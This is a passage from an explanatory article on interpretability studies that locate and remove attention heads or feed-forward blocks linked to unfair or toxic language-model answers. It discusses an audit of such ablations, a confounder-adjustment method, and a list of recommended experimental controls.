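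Among the selected sets, only the excluded set in the table seemed to succeed. Removing those heads from Llama lowered the share of unfair answers by 12.7 points, to 58.2%. But 25 of the 80 answers could not be classified. Alam leaves such answers out of the calculation, so 58.2% is 32 unfair answers out of 55. Counting them as "not unfair" would have given 32 out of 80, or 40%, and made the damage look like an even greater improvement.

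Broken text can also pass as a fair answer. In an earlier test on 100 questions, removing one random set of heads from Qwen turned 19 unfair answers into apparently fair or unclassifiable ones. Of these, 14 contained faults such as "People from the the north". After Alam excluded all faulty answers, the differences between the head sets disappeared. Han and colleagues' judge could only label answers fair or unfair, so it had no category for text that makes no sense.

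### Adjusting for the topic of a conversation

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a statistical way to keep an unrelated variable from misleading the search for components that cause toxic answers in text models. Political questions may get more toxic answers than others, so a component that responds to politics can look responsible for toxicity even if it does nothing to cause it.

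Their method treats the topic as a confounder of the question and the toxicity of the answer. It estimates the same kind of indirect effect as activation patching, but from ordinary runs. The researchers weight each question so that topic and question are no longer correlated. Patching does not need this adjustment because the researcher sets the activations directly.

They applied this to the feed-forward blocks of two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. After the adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly over the blocks, especially in Bloomz. Toxicity therefore looked less localised and harder to remove by editing a few components.

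The evidence is preliminary. The researchers sorted the questions into only three topics, and the share of toxic answers differed little between them (6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini). A more even spread could also result from noisier estimates. Repeating the calculation with randomly assigned topics would help check this, but the paper does not report doing so. It also leaves removing the located components to future work.

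Alam's audit shows how this kind of adjustment can go wrong. The adjustment corrects only for variables the researcher has thought of, and length, the obvious candidate, did not explain the scores. Length and the unfair label were also so closely linked in the original data that adjusting for one would have removed most of the other.

### Controls for a locate-and-remove study

Alam recommends several of the following controls, and the others address gaps in the X-ray study:

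- Make a second map from the same data using a rival explanation, such as length. If the two maps agree, run an experiment that varies the rival separately, because the correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.
- Change the cue in the input and measure the final answer as well as the attention. Make an equally large change elsewhere for comparison.
- Compare the selected heads with at least ten random sets from the same layers, and report the whole range of results.
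- Include a set of heads whose removal should have a visible effect. If the result is still null, test whether other heads have taken over before concluding that the cue is redundant.
- Check the output for broken text, and state how such answers enter the calculation.
- Confirm that the removal is active while the model generates its answers. Alam had to discard two runs because a software fault had switched it off, and the results looked just like a genuine null.

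For the X-rays, Muhumuza and Kalenzi also propose training on two sets of equal size, one with consistent annotations and one without any. This would show whether the head's behaviour depends on a link between text and disease in the training data. Most of the other controls need little compute, as Alam estimates that the entire audit took less than 40 hours on one free cloud GPU.
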